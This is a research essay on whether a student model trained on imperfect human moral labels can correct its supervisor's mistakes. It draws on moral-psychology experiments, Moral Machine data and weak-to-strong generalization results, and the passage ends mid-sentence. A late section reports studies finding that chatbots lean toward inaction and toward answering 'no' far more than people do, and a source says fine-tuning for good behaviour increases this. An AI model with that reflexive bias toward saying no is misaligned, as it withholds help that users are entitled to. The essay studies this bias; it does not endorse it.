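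The network itself kept the label. Its output layer could separate the case from the permissible ones even though its internal representation placed it near them. A student with the same ability would also keep the label, whether or not it was a mistake, so closeness in a student's representation doesn't guarantee that the student treats two cases alike. It may also matter that Guarini measured distances to whole groups. The nearest individual cases could well have been other killings to escape a burden, all of which the network classified as impermissible, so a vote among them would not have changed the label.

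A student that reads ordinary stories must also identify the relevant features itself. Guarini compares a sentence saying that Jack rapes Jill with one saying that Huey enslaves Dewey. The descriptions share no stated feature, but someone who learns the concept of autonomy, the ability to direct one's own life, may come to see the two acts as much more alike. Guarini's network would need new training to make that change, and he doubts that people make it by retraining on every old case.

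A large language model has probably been exposed to the concept of autonomy many times before it is trained on any supervisor labels, so it may already represent the two acts as similar. The student could then use autonomy as one of Shin and colleagues' hard features to correct a supervisor that relies only on words such as "slave". Whether it does depends on which concepts shape its representation, and there is no reason to think a model learns every morally important concept equally well.

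## How often human moral judgments change between nearly identical cases

Moral psychologists often write pairs of cases that differ in a single detail and ask people to judge both. Their experiments show how often the verdict changes and what form the change takes. The form matters more for error correction, because only some forms leave most cases surrounded by similar cases with the same correct label.

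### Gradual change, thresholds and irregular reversals

Imagine 100 lies ordered by how much harm they do, from false praise of a haircut to a fraud that makes someone lose their home. The share of people who call a lie wrong might rise gradually along the line. Or lies might be permissible up to a certain amount of harm and wrong beyond it. Or the right label might switch irregularly between permissible and wrong, so that we could infer little about a lie from the labels on either side of it.

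Suppose ten of the 100 lies are permissible, and each lie's neighbors are the two lies on each side of it. With a threshold, the ten least harmful lies are the permissible ones. Only the two permissible lies and the two wrong lies closest to the threshold have a neighbor with a different label, so there are four boundary cases. If the ten permissible lies are scattered at random, there are about 41 boundary cases on average. In an earlier example, the correction bound still held when about 29 percent of all cases were boundary cases. With those figures, it could cover the threshold but not the scattered labels.

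A gradual change in opinion causes no more trouble than a threshold. If the right label is the majority verdict, it changes at the point where half of people disapprove. If the right label is the whole distribution of verdicts, it changes little between neighboring lies. But near the halfway point, one person's verdict is nearly as likely to be approval as disapproval, so a supervisor who shares common opinion will be least reliable on boundary cases.

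### Trolley cases

The best-known minimal pairs in moral psychology concern a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In *Switch*, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In *Footbridge*, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. In *Loop*, diverting the trolley saves the five only because it hits a person on the side track and is stopped by their body.

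Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers to the three dilemmas from 70,000 visitors to a website. In the average country, 81 percent approved of the sacrifice in Switch, 72 percent in Loop and 51 percent in Footbridge. The order was the same in every country. Each participant judged all three, so in the average country at least 30 percent must have approved of the sacrifice in Switch but not in Footbridge.

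This looks like gradual change, but whether the right label changes depends on who votes. The average figures show a majority approving in all three dilemmas, though only just in Footbridge, where earlier studies usually found that most people reject the push. Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of their participants were young, college-educated men, and cite evidence that people born after 1990 accept such sacrifices more readily than earlier generations did. The gap between Loop and Footbridge also varied considerably between countries, so the majority label for Footbridge is probably "wrong" in some countries and "not wrong" in others.

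Footbridge differs from Switch in several ways at once. To find out which of them people respond to, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, wrote four versions of Footbridge and gave each participant one of them to rate on a nine-point scale of acceptability:

- The agent pushes the victim by hand (154 participants).
- The agent pushes the victim with a pole (72).
- The agent stands beside the victim and opens a trapdoor with a switch (160).
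- The agent opens the trapdoor with a switch from a distance (82).

People's ratings depended on *personal force*, meaning that the agent's own muscles produce the force that hits the victim. Distance and touching the victim made no significant difference. People rated the pole as less acceptable than the nearby switch by 0.4 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who read about the switch would give a higher rating than a random person who read about the pole about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

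A small change can therefore shift opinion reliably without changing the typical verdict. In a second experiment, 91 people judged a person who saves five swimmers by getting a passenger off an overloaded speedboat, leaving the passenger to drown. On a scale where 1 means "forbidden" and 4 means "permissible", the average was 2.3 if the person pushed the passenger with an oar and 3.3 if the person accelerated so that the passenger fell off. The difference is fairly large, but both averages are below "permissible".

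### When people accept breaking a rule

Thresholds are easiest to see when researchers vary one quantity and hold everything else constant. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) describes a lake where 20 vacationers fish. A new hook would let each of them catch many more fish. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish die out. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will.

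In an experiment with 608 participants, 76 percent found it acceptable for John to use a fishing hook when no one else wanted to use it, but only 44 percent did when everyone else would have liked to use it but had decided not to. John's action and its result are the same in both stories, so a measure of similarity based on actual consequences would treat them as identical. Levine and colleagues explain the difference by *universalization*, in which people ask what would happen if everyone felt free to act the same way. In another experiment, with 250 participants, everyone in the story was interested in the hook. Approval was 93 percent when no number of users could harm the fish and 51 percent when more than five users would wipe them out. This difference is larger than in the first experiment, but a majority approved in both cases.

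A third experiment set the number of interested people at six values from 0 to 19. In one version of the story, the fish began to suffer at four users and died out at seven. In the other, the figures were 10 and 14. Approval fell fastest around the range given in each version. Across the six cases, 55 percent of participants always approved and 18 percent always disapproved. The other 27 percent changed their verdict at least once over the five moves, so on average at least about 5 percent of verdicts changed between adjacent cases.

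*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) presents 148 short cases in which someone might break a rule, with verdicts from people in the United States. The rules forbid cutting in line, interfering with another person's property, and cannonballing into the pool at an imaginary summer camp. The cases differ in who gains, who loses and whether the act defeats the purpose of the rule. Of 86 people, 5 percent would let someone whose flight leaves in three hours skip to the front of a line, but 88 percent would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order without waiting.

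Universalization can explain this contrast. If everyone with three hours to spare felt free to cut in, there would hardly be a line left, whereas few people urgently need medical care. Imagining a world without lines in full detail would be very hard, because everyone in it would be anticipating what everyone else does. *How do People Universalize?* compares several simplified ways people might do it. If people reason this way, the single question of what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same can account for many exceptions, and a student that learned to answer it would not need to learn each exception separately.

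The property cases come closest to an ordered scale. A stranger asks a man called Hank to damage the property of Hank's neighbor, and either offers him between $100 and $1 million or threatens to kill Hank's son if he refuses. Three percent of 60 people thought it was acceptable for Hank to break all of his neighbor's windows for $100. With his son's life at stake, 87 percent thought it was acceptable for him to paint over a mural by the neighbor's daughter. If approval never falls as the stakes rise, the majority verdict for each kind of damage can change at most once across the five steps between adjacent offers.

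The swimming-pool cases are less orderly because the same detail can matter or not depending on why the rule exists. If the camp wants to protect the children's art from water, being too small to make much noise when she jumps doesn't excuse a child, and only 32 percent of participants would let her jump. If the camp wanted to protect an art class from noise, the same fact would be a good excuse. This reversal looks irregular to anyone who compares only the children, but it is predictable from the rule's purpose.

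Added context can reverse most everyday norms. Setting a fire, for example, is fine at a campsite on a cold night. *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (2023) is about contexts of this kind. But the existence of such contexts doesn't tell us how often they occur, and most details that someone could add to a story don't change the judgment. In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, someone who is asked to walk a dog can reasonably refuse because it had a walk 30 minutes ago, but not because the neighbors don't walk theirs.

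In these experiments, judgments often changed gradually and sometimes at a threshold, but there was little sign of irregular reversals. The experiments weren't designed to find such reversals, though. The researchers varied features they already expected to matter, and averaging over many people smooths out individual inconsistencies. Framing and order effects can change a verdict without changing anything morally relevant, so they are better counted as possible supervisor errors than as boundary cases.

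### How far a simple sum of features predicts verdicts

If a verdict depends on whether a sum of separate considerations passes a threshold, a given change to one consideration shifts the sum by the same amount in every case. It therefore reverses the verdict only in cases that were already close enough to the threshold. If the considerations interact, the same change can also reverse verdicts in cases further from the threshold.

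The Moral Machine website, which also hosted Awad and colleagues' trolley experiment, is a good place to test this. Visitors decide whom a self-driving car should kill when it cannot avoid killing someone. The possible victims include men, women, children, doctors, criminals, dogs and cats. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) analyzed 15.2 million decisions between two groups of pedestrians.

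Their basic model gives each side of the road a value:

value = Σ (worth of each type of victim × number of that type) + Σ (weight of each principle that applies)

At first, the two principles penalized a side that could be saved only by swerving and a side that was crossing illegally. If the values of the left and right sides are *L* and *R*, the model predicts that a share e^L / (e^L + e^R) of people will save the left side. That share is half when the values are equal and 73 percent when the left side's value is higher by one. The worths and weights are chosen to best fit the decisions.

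Agrawal and colleagues also trained a neural network, which could combine the features in any way. They then looked for dilemmas where the predictions of the simple model and the network differed most, worked out what the simple model had left out, and added it to that model as a new principle. They repeated this four times.

| Model | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The two penalties alone | 63.0% |
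| Worth of the victims alone | 71.9% |
| Both together | 75.6% |
| With six comparisons between groups, such as humans against animals | 76.0% |
| With further comparisons | 76.4% |
| With combinations of two principles | 76.4% |
| With combinations of three principles | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Best possible from the actual votes on each dilemma | 80.4% |

Guessing would get half of the decisions right, so the simple sum achieves about 84 percent of the possible improvement over guessing, and adding all the principles raises this to 88 percent. Both figures probably understate the models' performance, because Agrawal and colleagues calculated the best possible score by predicting the votes from those same votes.

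Despite these averages, the sum gives the wrong majority verdict in whole groups of dilemmas. When a human was crossing illegally and the car could spare them only by swerving into an animal crossing legally, the penalties for swerving and for breaking the law could outweigh the human's greater worth. In the worst case, the model predicted that 70 percent of people would let the car kill the human, but only 30 percent did. Agrawal and colleagues fixed this by adding a principle that favors humans in any choice between humans and animals. They then had to make an exception for criminals, whom people were less willing to save. In a new experiment, participants saved a criminal over a dog 11 to 28 percent less often than they saved other people.

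Another exception involved children. Suppose the choice is between a girl and an old woman, and we add an adult woman to both sides. If people simply added up the value of the individuals on each side, the additions would cancel out and their choices would stay the same. Their choices did stay roughly the same, except when the girl's side was crossing illegally. People then held the offense against the girl and the woman together more than against the girl alone, presumably because they excuse a child who doesn't know better but not an adult. A follow-up experiment supported this fairly well, with a significant difference in three of the four comparisons where Agrawal and colleagues expected one.

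Interactions like these are rare compared with the number possible. Agrawal and colleagues count more than 11,000 potential three-way combinations of the basic features, yet a short search by hand found enough of them to match the neural network. This is encouraging, since a student doesn't have to learn thousands of unrelated exceptions. But the result may not carry over to ordinary moral life, because the Moral Machine shows only a few features. Participants never learn, for example, that the old woman is the driver's mother or that the doctor caused the accident.

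The same data also contain an apparent irregular reversal that, judging by similar cases, was probably an error. In one dilemma, a car was heading toward a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and could swerve into a dog and three cats instead. According to the data, 99.4 percent of 649 people chose to kill the humans. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 similar dilemmas, in which only 11 to 26 percent did, and the neural network predicted 17 percent for this one. Chance could hardly explain so large a gap among 649 people, so something probably went wrong when the website recorded their answers.

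This is a real example of using neighboring cases to correct a moral label. It works because the odd dilemma, unlike the case of the promise broken to save a life, has no feature that could justify a different verdict.

### Why one contrast cannot fix a feature's weight

Philosophers also use minimal pairs to test whether a feature matters morally. In 1975, James Rachels described two men who each set out to drown a young cousin. One does so, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and stands by until the boy dies. Neither man seems better than the other, so Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting someone die.

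Kagan (1988) objected to this style of argument in *The additive fallacy*. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that such arguments assume that a feature that matters at all must make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that feature. Kagan traced this assumption to another, that an act's moral status is the sum of the separate effects of its features.

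Kagan objects that other pairs of cases support the opposite conclusion. Suppose a driver is hurrying to save five people. In one case the driver passes a stranger who will die without help, and in the other the driver has to run over a stranger lying in the road. Most people would think running over the stranger much worse. If Rachels's pair proves that killing is no worse than letting die, this pair proves that it is worse. Kagan also asks why the effects of features should add up rather than, say, multiply. If they multiply, a feature that matters a great deal in one case may make no difference in another where the value of some other feature is zero.

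Greene and colleagues found such a pattern in people's judgments. They reanalyzed an earlier study's ratings of 19 dilemmas, which used the same seven-point scale as the speedboat case. In some dilemmas the agent uses the victim's death or injury as a means to save others, and in the rest the harm is a side effect.

| | Harm is a means | Harm is a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| No personal force | 3.58 | 4.25 |
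| Personal force | 2.92 | 4.53 |

Personal force lowers the rating by 0.66 points when the harm is a means, but raises it by 0.28 when the harm is a side effect, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If the effects of personal force and of harming as a means added up, an act with both would score about 3.9, which is about a point higher than it does. Someone who compared only the side-effect dilemmas would conclude that personal force never matters. There were only three to six dilemmas of each kind, but an experiment with new dilemmas and 366 people found a similar interaction.

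Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, replies that adding up values can still work if we include the right features. The example is Kant's view that happiness makes things better when a virtuous person enjoys it and worse when a vicious person does. No fixed value for happiness can capture this, but a sum can if it also counts whether people get what they deserve.

The mistake, according to Brown, is to assume that the value of two facts together is always the value of one plus the value of the other:

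v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y)

This counts whatever the two facts have in common twice. If *X* and *Y* are the same fact, the formula gives v(X) = 2v(X), so every fact would have a value of zero. Brown's corrected version adds to v(X) only the part of *Y* that doesn't overlap with *X*:

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(not-X or Y)

With this definition, almost any ranking of complete situations can be written as a sum.

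So asking whether moral judgments are additive isn't very informative. Agrawal and colleagues' final model is also a sum, but some of its terms stand for combinations of features. With a separate term for every possible case, a sum could reproduce any set of verdicts, even completely irregular ones. The more important questions for a student are how few terms are enough and whether each term applies to many cases. Because a single contrast can mislead, supervisors need to label each feature in several contexts.

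### Do factual labels change less suddenly?

A small change in wording can also change whether a factual statement is true. "17 is a prime number" becomes false if 17 is replaced with 18. In a computer program, replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to" may make a loop read one item too many and crash the program. Such changes do not by themselves rule out error correction, since the method that Anthropic's research agents found recovered 0.94 of the performance gap on mathematics.

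*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) turns this sensitivity into a test for language models. It defines the local decision boundary around a case as all the cases within a chosen distance of it, with their correct labels. A *contrast set* is any sample of those cases, and a model is consistent on the set only if it labels every member correctly. Experts pick or write the members, often by making small edits that change the correct label. ETHICS also contains contrast sets, such as groups of four claims about what someone deserves that differ by only a few words, where two are reasonable and two are unreasonable.

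Contrast sets show that sudden changes occur in both domains, but not where they are more common, because the writers were looking for them. The film-review test has the opposite bias, since it excluded paraphrases that seemed to change the correct label. Morality therefore looks uniquely unstable if we compare trolley dilemmas with those paraphrases, but ordinary if we compare them with a contrast set of arithmetic problems.

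A fair comparison would select and alter moral and factual cases in the same way, for instance by having one language model change a random detail in each. Both sets should also have the same share of each label, because that share affects how often labels differ by chance. Two cases picked at random have different labels half the time when the labels are evenly divided, but only 18 percent of the time when the division is 90/10. Finally, the labels should be equally noisy. Moral labels usually come from a handful of votes, while arithmetic has an exact answer key, so researchers should have the same number of people vote on the factual questions and use those votes as the labels.

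Even if the flip rates turned out to be equal, we would still often lack a procedure that everyone accepts for checking a moral reversal, like the one we have for checking whether 17 is prime. A student that gets the reversal wrong may therefore go uncorrected.

### Estimating the share of boundary cases from ordinary cases

Researchers choose dilemmas that are close to the boundary, which makes boundary cases look more common than they are. In Jin and colleagues' collection, people approve of cutting in line in half of the cases, but few people would say half of all people who cut in line are justified.

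A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 21 equally important considerations each favor "wrong" or "not wrong", and the side with more of them wins. A case is then a boundary case, in the sense that reversing one consideration would reverse the verdict, only if the division is 11 to 10. If each consideration favors "wrong" with probability *p*, independently of the others, the share of such cases is

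352,716 × (p(1 − p))¹⁰

where 352,716 is the number of ways to choose 10 considerations out of 21. When the considerations are evenly balanced (*p* = 0.5), this comes to 34 percent. When they mostly favor one side (*p* = 0.3 or 0.7), it is only 6 percent. The moral rule is the same each time, and only the selection of cases differs. Dilemmas resemble the balanced cases, while everyday conduct is probably much more one-sided.

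To estimate the share properly, researchers could start with a random sample of the cases the student will have to judge, such as moral questions that people ask a chatbot. They would then choose neighbors for each case by a fixed procedure that ignores the verdict, such as taking the nearest other cases in the student's representation or changing details at random. Separate groups of people would judge the original cases and the neighbors, and could first ask for any missing facts.

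The share of boundary cases depends heavily on how many neighbors each case has. If each neighbor independently has a 3 percent chance of having a different right label, then 26 percent of cases with ten neighbors are boundary cases, but only 3 percent of cases with one neighbor are. Researchers should therefore also report the flip rate for single pairs, which is the more useful figure for average robustness.

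They also have to allow for wavering, since people sometimes reverse their verdict on the very same case. If *b* is the rate of such reversals and *o* is the observed flip rate between neighbors, the true flip rate is approximately

(o − b) / (1 − 2b)

provided that there are two possible verdicts and people waver independently and equally often on both cases. Suppose the same people judged both members of each pair a week apart and gave different verdicts 20 percent of the time. With *b* at 14 percent, as in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest of sacrificial dilemmas, the true flip rate would be only about 8 percent. Reversals are probably rarer on everyday cases, so researchers should measure *b* on the same sample.

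If the true share of boundary cases is around 8 percent and the labels are reliable, about 700 randomly chosen cases are enough to estimate it to within 2 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. The estimate would hold only for the population the cases came from. A hospital ethics committee mostly sees cases that others found too hard to settle, so a student that advises it would encounter many more boundary cases than one that answers questions about everyday manners.

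## Whether supervisors' moral mistakes are scattered or systematic

Even if boundary cases turn out to be rare, a student can fail to correct its supervisor because of where the supervisor's mistakes fall.

### Two supervisors with the same error rate

Suppose two supervisors label 1,000 stories about harm. In 800 of them someone causes the harm, for example by deliberately handing a colleague the wrong medicine. In the other 200 someone lets it happen, for example by watching a colleague pick up the wrong medicine and saying nothing. Assume for now that all 1,000 should be labeled "wrong". One supervisor is careless and mislabels 200 stories at random. The other is careful but excuses anyone who lets harm happen, so it mislabels those 200 stories.

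Suppose we relabel each story by a majority vote among eleven labels, its own and those of its ten nearest neighbors. Under the careless supervisor, each label has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, and a story ends up mislabeled only if at least six of the eleven are wrong. This happens about 1.2 percent of the time, so the number of mistakes falls from 200 to about 12.

Under the supervisor who excuses omissions, the result depends on how well the measure of similarity separates omissions from acts:

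| Share of an omission's neighbors that are also omissions | Mistakes left after the vote |
|---|---|
| 20% (the measure ignores the difference) | about 12 |
| 40% | about 74 |
| 60% | about 167 |
| 100% | 200 |

These figures treat each neighbor as an independent draw. In the first row, omissions are spread evenly among the acts, and the vote removes the bias as easily as careless errors. In the last row, every vote on an omission is unanimous and wrong. The mislabeled stories have no correctly labeled neighbors, so the expansion is zero.

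A supervisor's mistakes are therefore systematic only relative to a particular student. For example, a student that can't tell omissions from acts can't learn a supervisor's mistake of excusing omissions.

### Experiments that varied the pattern of mistakes

In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Burns and colleagues tested how much the pattern of a supervisor's mistakes matters. They used SciQ, a set of science questions, each paired with a correct or incorrect answer. They recorded a mid-sized language model's internal representation of each question as a long list of numbers, then trained simple linear classifiers on those lists to act as supervisors and students. The supervisors could use only the first part of each list, while the students could use more of it. A student could therefore reproduce its supervisor's rule exactly by ignoring the extra numbers. The supervisors trained on 10,000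 questions, then labeled another 13,000 for the students.

The students barely improved on these supervisors and copied many of their mistakes.

Burns and colleagues then flipped some of the correct labels at random until the whole set was exactly as accurate as the supervisors had been. Students trained on this set became substantially more accurate than its labels.

In a third version, Burns and colleagues combined the two kinds of mistake. They randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor that used the first 300 numbers. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, so it removed the random mistakes and kept the reproducible ones.

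The third version is probably closest to human labels, which surely contain both kinds of mistake. It also shows that being more accurate than the supervisor's labels is weak evidence that a student has corrected a bias. Suppose 20 percent of the labels are wrong, half through carelessness and half through a bias. A student that corrects all the careless mistakes but none of the biased ones reaches 90 percent accuracy. If the ceiling is 100 percent, it has recovered half of the performance gap but is still as biased as its supervisor.

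The next experiment used whole language models and several datasets. For each dataset, Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same error rate but different mistakes:

- the mistakes of a small model, as in their main experiments
- random mistakes
- mistakes on the longest texts
- mistakes on the shortest texts
- mistakes on the cases where a large model trained on correct labels was least confident
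- mistakes on the cases where that model was most confidently correct

Students' improvement on the labels varied widely between these sets. When the mistakes came from a small model, students often improved at first and then started learning the mistakes. When the mistakes were on the longest texts, students learned them much faster. When the mistakes were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

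Length is an easy pattern to learn because a student can see it in every text and apply it without understanding the question. "Excuse the person if they only stood by" is also a short rule, and a large language model can probably recognize when someone only stood by.

In the last experiment, Burns and colleagues added text such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" to each question, choosing "correct" or "incorrect" to match the supervisor's label. The student could then fit every label by repeating that word. On average, it recovered 0.002 of the performance gap, effectively zero, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. Rewarding the student for confident predictions had raised recovery to about 0.8 on the original tasks. Here it raised recovery only to 0.046, although it helped more on a few tasks.

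Real training data don't include the supervisor's answer in the question, but a model that can predict what a typical person would say about a moral case can work out the likely label for itself. Small models' answers seem to be hard to predict and copy in this way. In the main experiments, larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, even though the larger students had more capacity to learn those mistakes.

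Deliberately adding random mistakes to labels may not hide a bias in them. When Burns and colleagues added noise to a small model's labels, the students matched those labels less closely, especially early in training, but did not become more accurate.

Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments exactly, but later theoretical work suggests the same conclusion. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student can do better than a supervisor that was too loosely constrained in its own training. Such a supervisor has fitted accidents of its training data, and a more tightly constrained student avoids some of the resulting errors. In another of their models, the student adds hard features that the supervisor can't use, much as in Shin and colleagues' account. Neither mechanism obviously helps with a bias that the student can represent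 just as well as the supervisor.

Li and Cai add that the best supervisor can depend on the student, because students differ in which mistakes they filter out. The most accurate supervisor can therefore be the wrong choice. If a careless supervisor is wrong on 25 percent of the stories about harm and a biased one on 20 percent, a student that easily recognizes omissions would probably learn more from the careless one. People are also often confident about their moral mistakes, and *Trust Functions* cites earlier work in which confidently wrong labels completely disrupted a student's learning when the cases differed from those the supervisor had trained on.

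### Order effects

Some human moral mistakes would look random to a student even though psychologists can predict them. The clearest example is that people's judgments depend on the order in which they read cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared professional philosophers with other academics and with non-academics, and found order effects of similar size in all three groups. One pair of cases resembled Footbridge and Switch, with a runaway boxcar instead of a trolley. Of the philosophers who read the pushing case first, 73 percent judged the two acts morally equal, compared with 54 percent of those who read it second.

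A follow-up, *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), tested whether expertise or careful thought would help. The participants, 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, rated each act from 1 ("extremely morally good") to 7 ("extremely morally bad"). Diverting the boxcar scored 3.2 on average when people read about it first and 4.2 when they read about it second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations that moves the average from the good side of the scale to the bad side. Ratings of the push changed by only 0.18 standard deviations.

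Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. The order effects were no smaller for them, or for philosophers who said they were experts on these cases or already had stable opinions about them. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), published on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, later studies confirmed that philosophers are subject to order effects. It is less certain that order affects which general principles philosophers accept. In 2012, 62 percent of philosophers who read about the diversion first accepted that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect, compared with 46 percent of those who read about the push first. In the 2015 study, the figures were 59 and 62 percent.

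The order in which someone reads cases doesn't change whether an act is wrong, so an order effect produces mistakes on any account that gives each act a single right label. The majority verdict is a partial exception, because it may itself depend on the order in which the voters read the cases. An order effect might also reflect learning, if the first case teaches people something relevant to the second. This is plausible for beginners, but less so for ethicists who have known both cases for years.

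Order effects are still among the easier biases for a student to correct, because nothing in a story shows what the annotator read before it. If each annotator sees the cases in a different random order, the mistakes are scattered, and correct labels on similar cases can outweigh them. If every annotator sees the same order, all the labels on a given story shift in the same direction, so adding annotators won't help.

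### Framing effects

The student can see how a case is worded, so mistakes that depend on the wording are easier to learn. Participants in the 2015 study also chose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 800 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save no one. A second group read the same options described in terms of deaths, and some participants read a similar story about a nuclear accident. Across both stories, 32 percent of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described people being "saved", and 79 percent did when they described people who would "die". For the other academics, the figures were 43 and 83 percent.

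Because the versions were assigned at random, these figures imply that at least 47 percent of the philosophers would have answered differently if they had read the other version. The true share could be higher, because switches in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. If the two versions are equivalent, at least 23 percent of the answers the philosophers would give across both versions are mistakes, since one of each switcher's two answers must be wrong, as with people who reverse their verdicts over time.

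One objection is that the versions are not quite equivalent. "200 people will be saved" may suggest that at least 200 will be saved, and "600 people will die" that at least 600 will die. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that people who read the wording this way should respond to it the same way in a second story. But participants' second answers moved toward those of people who had started with the opposite wording.

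This example is also unusually strong. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with a total of 49,564 participants. When different people read the two versions, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, which fell to 0.22 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. At that size, someone who read the more favorable version would give a higher rating than someone who read the other version about 56 percent of the time.

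A framing effect is a mistake if the right answer is the one an ideal judge would give, or if the person would withdraw one of the two answers on reflection. But if researchers collect votes on each version separately and treat the majority as right, the philosophers' inconsistency doesn't count as a mistake. The right label is then "gamble" for one version and "don't gamble" for the other, so a student that changes its answer with the wording is marked correct on both.

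If the training data include both versions and the student represents them as similar, the conflicting labels at least make it harder for the student to learn either answer with confidence. If the data include only the version about deaths, there is no conflicting label.

### Omissions and numbers

People tend to judge harm less severely when someone lets it happen than when someone causes it. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combined 21 samples from 13 articles and found an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide 95 percent confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.77. The difference was larger when people judged wrongness or blame than when they decided what to do.

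Whether this is a bias depends on one's moral view. An ideal judge who cares only about outcomes would call it a mistake. Someone who thinks that running over a stranger is worse than driving past one who needs help would say that people are responding to a real moral difference. If the standard is the majority verdict, it is not a mistake when most people share it. Some people endorse the distinction after thinking about it and others reject it, so by the standard of considered judgment it is a mistake only for those who reject it.

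In the earlier example, we avoided this dispute by assuming that all 1,000 stories deserved the label "wrong". Without that assumption, we can't tell whether a student that excuses the 200 omissions has copied its supervisor's bias or learned a moral distinction, because the labels, the neighbors and the training are the same in both cases.

Annotators may also neglect how many people an act affects. They might judge a factory that poisons 1,000 people no more harshly than one that poisons ten. A single effect size for this bias would be misleading, because much depends on what people compare. The number of victims clearly influenced decisions on the Moral Machine website, where visitors see both groups of potential victims side by side, but it may matter less when annotators see one case at a time.

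Neglecting numbers is a mistake under any moral theory that gives weight to each person harmed, and most people would probably agree on reflection. It often won't affect a simple label, since poisoning ten people and poisoning 1,000 are both wrong. It matters more when supervisors have to weigh a harm to many against a benefit to a few. If the stories state the numbers, a student can learn that the labels don't depend on them, and so neglect them too.

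*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that developers can reduce some social biases by balancing the training data, but that cognitive biases pervade ordinary language, and correcting one requires deciding what should replace it. The article suggests judging a bias partly by how well it works in practice. For omissions, that test would require people to agree on what counts as working well, which is part of what they disagree about.

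### Biases that are stronger in models than in people

So far we have assumed that the student is neutral and learns whatever the supervisor's labels contain, but some models already have a stronger version of the bias than people do. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with people. Their first study used 13 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as whistleblowing and assisted suicide, and nine problems in which self-interest conflicts with the common good. In the moral dilemmas, the chatbots preferred inaction more strongly than 285 people from a representative US sample did.

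404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that when altruism conflicted with self-interest, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to do something. The chatbots also chose it about half the time when it required action, such as quitting a job, but they chose it 99.25 percent of the time when it required only carrying on as before.

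Cheung and colleagues also found that the chatbots tended to answer "no" however a question was phrased, a bias that people hardly have. Suppose your roommate needs help while you are on an important call. A chatbot with this bias says no both when asked whether you should leave the call to help and when asked whether you should stay on it. In everyday dilemmas adapted from "Am I the Asshole?", rephrasing the question changed answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four chatbots.

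These chatbots are now old, and newer ones may behave differently, but the problem has not disappeared with better models. PsyPost describes an experiment in which 14 models, including some from the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families, played a game where they chose between baskets of hidden prizes. Misleading nudges influenced the models far more than they influenced people, though the game involved no moral judgments.

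A student like this can make mistakes beyond those in its supervisor's labels. For example, if a supervisor correctly condemns most harmful omissions but wrongly excuses a few, a student that starts with a strong preference for inaction may fit the few mistaken labels more easily than the many correct ones. Training has to overcome this preference before it can correct any of the supervisor's mistakes.

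Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find out where the biases came from. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the version trained as a chatbot strongly favored both inaction and answering "no". The version with pretraining alone did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that chatbot training introduced the biases, even though its purpose was to make the model behave well. However, the comparison covers only one family of models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, attribute cognitive biases in general mainly to pretraining, with later training modifying them.

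The origin of a bias matters when choosing a student. Researchers can avoid a bias caused by chatbot training by starting from the pretrained model, but if the bias comes from pretraining, every student built on that model may have it before seeing any supervisor labels. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) may describe an example of a bias from pretraining. It reports that people and language models both tend to blame driverless cars too readily, and suggests that models can learn such attitudes from human writing. When the supervisor and the student have the same bias, they agree on the mistaken label, and nothing in training pushes the student away from it.

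### Shared mistakes look like agreement

Researchers usually treat disagreement among annotators as a sign of poor labels and agreement as a sign of good ones. This is reasonable when mistakes are random, because different people make them on different cases. But annotators who share a bias tend to agree on the wrong label, and disagreement can mean that some of them avoided the mistake.

Consider two groups of annotators labeling the 1,000 stories about harm, again assuming that every story deserves the label "wrong". In the careless group, each person mislabels any given story 20 percent of the time. In the biased group, nine out of ten people excuse every omission, and nobody makes any other mistake. The two groups are about equally accurate, with mistakes in 20 percent of the first group's labels and 18 percent of the second's. On a story about an omission, five annotators from each group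 would do as follows:

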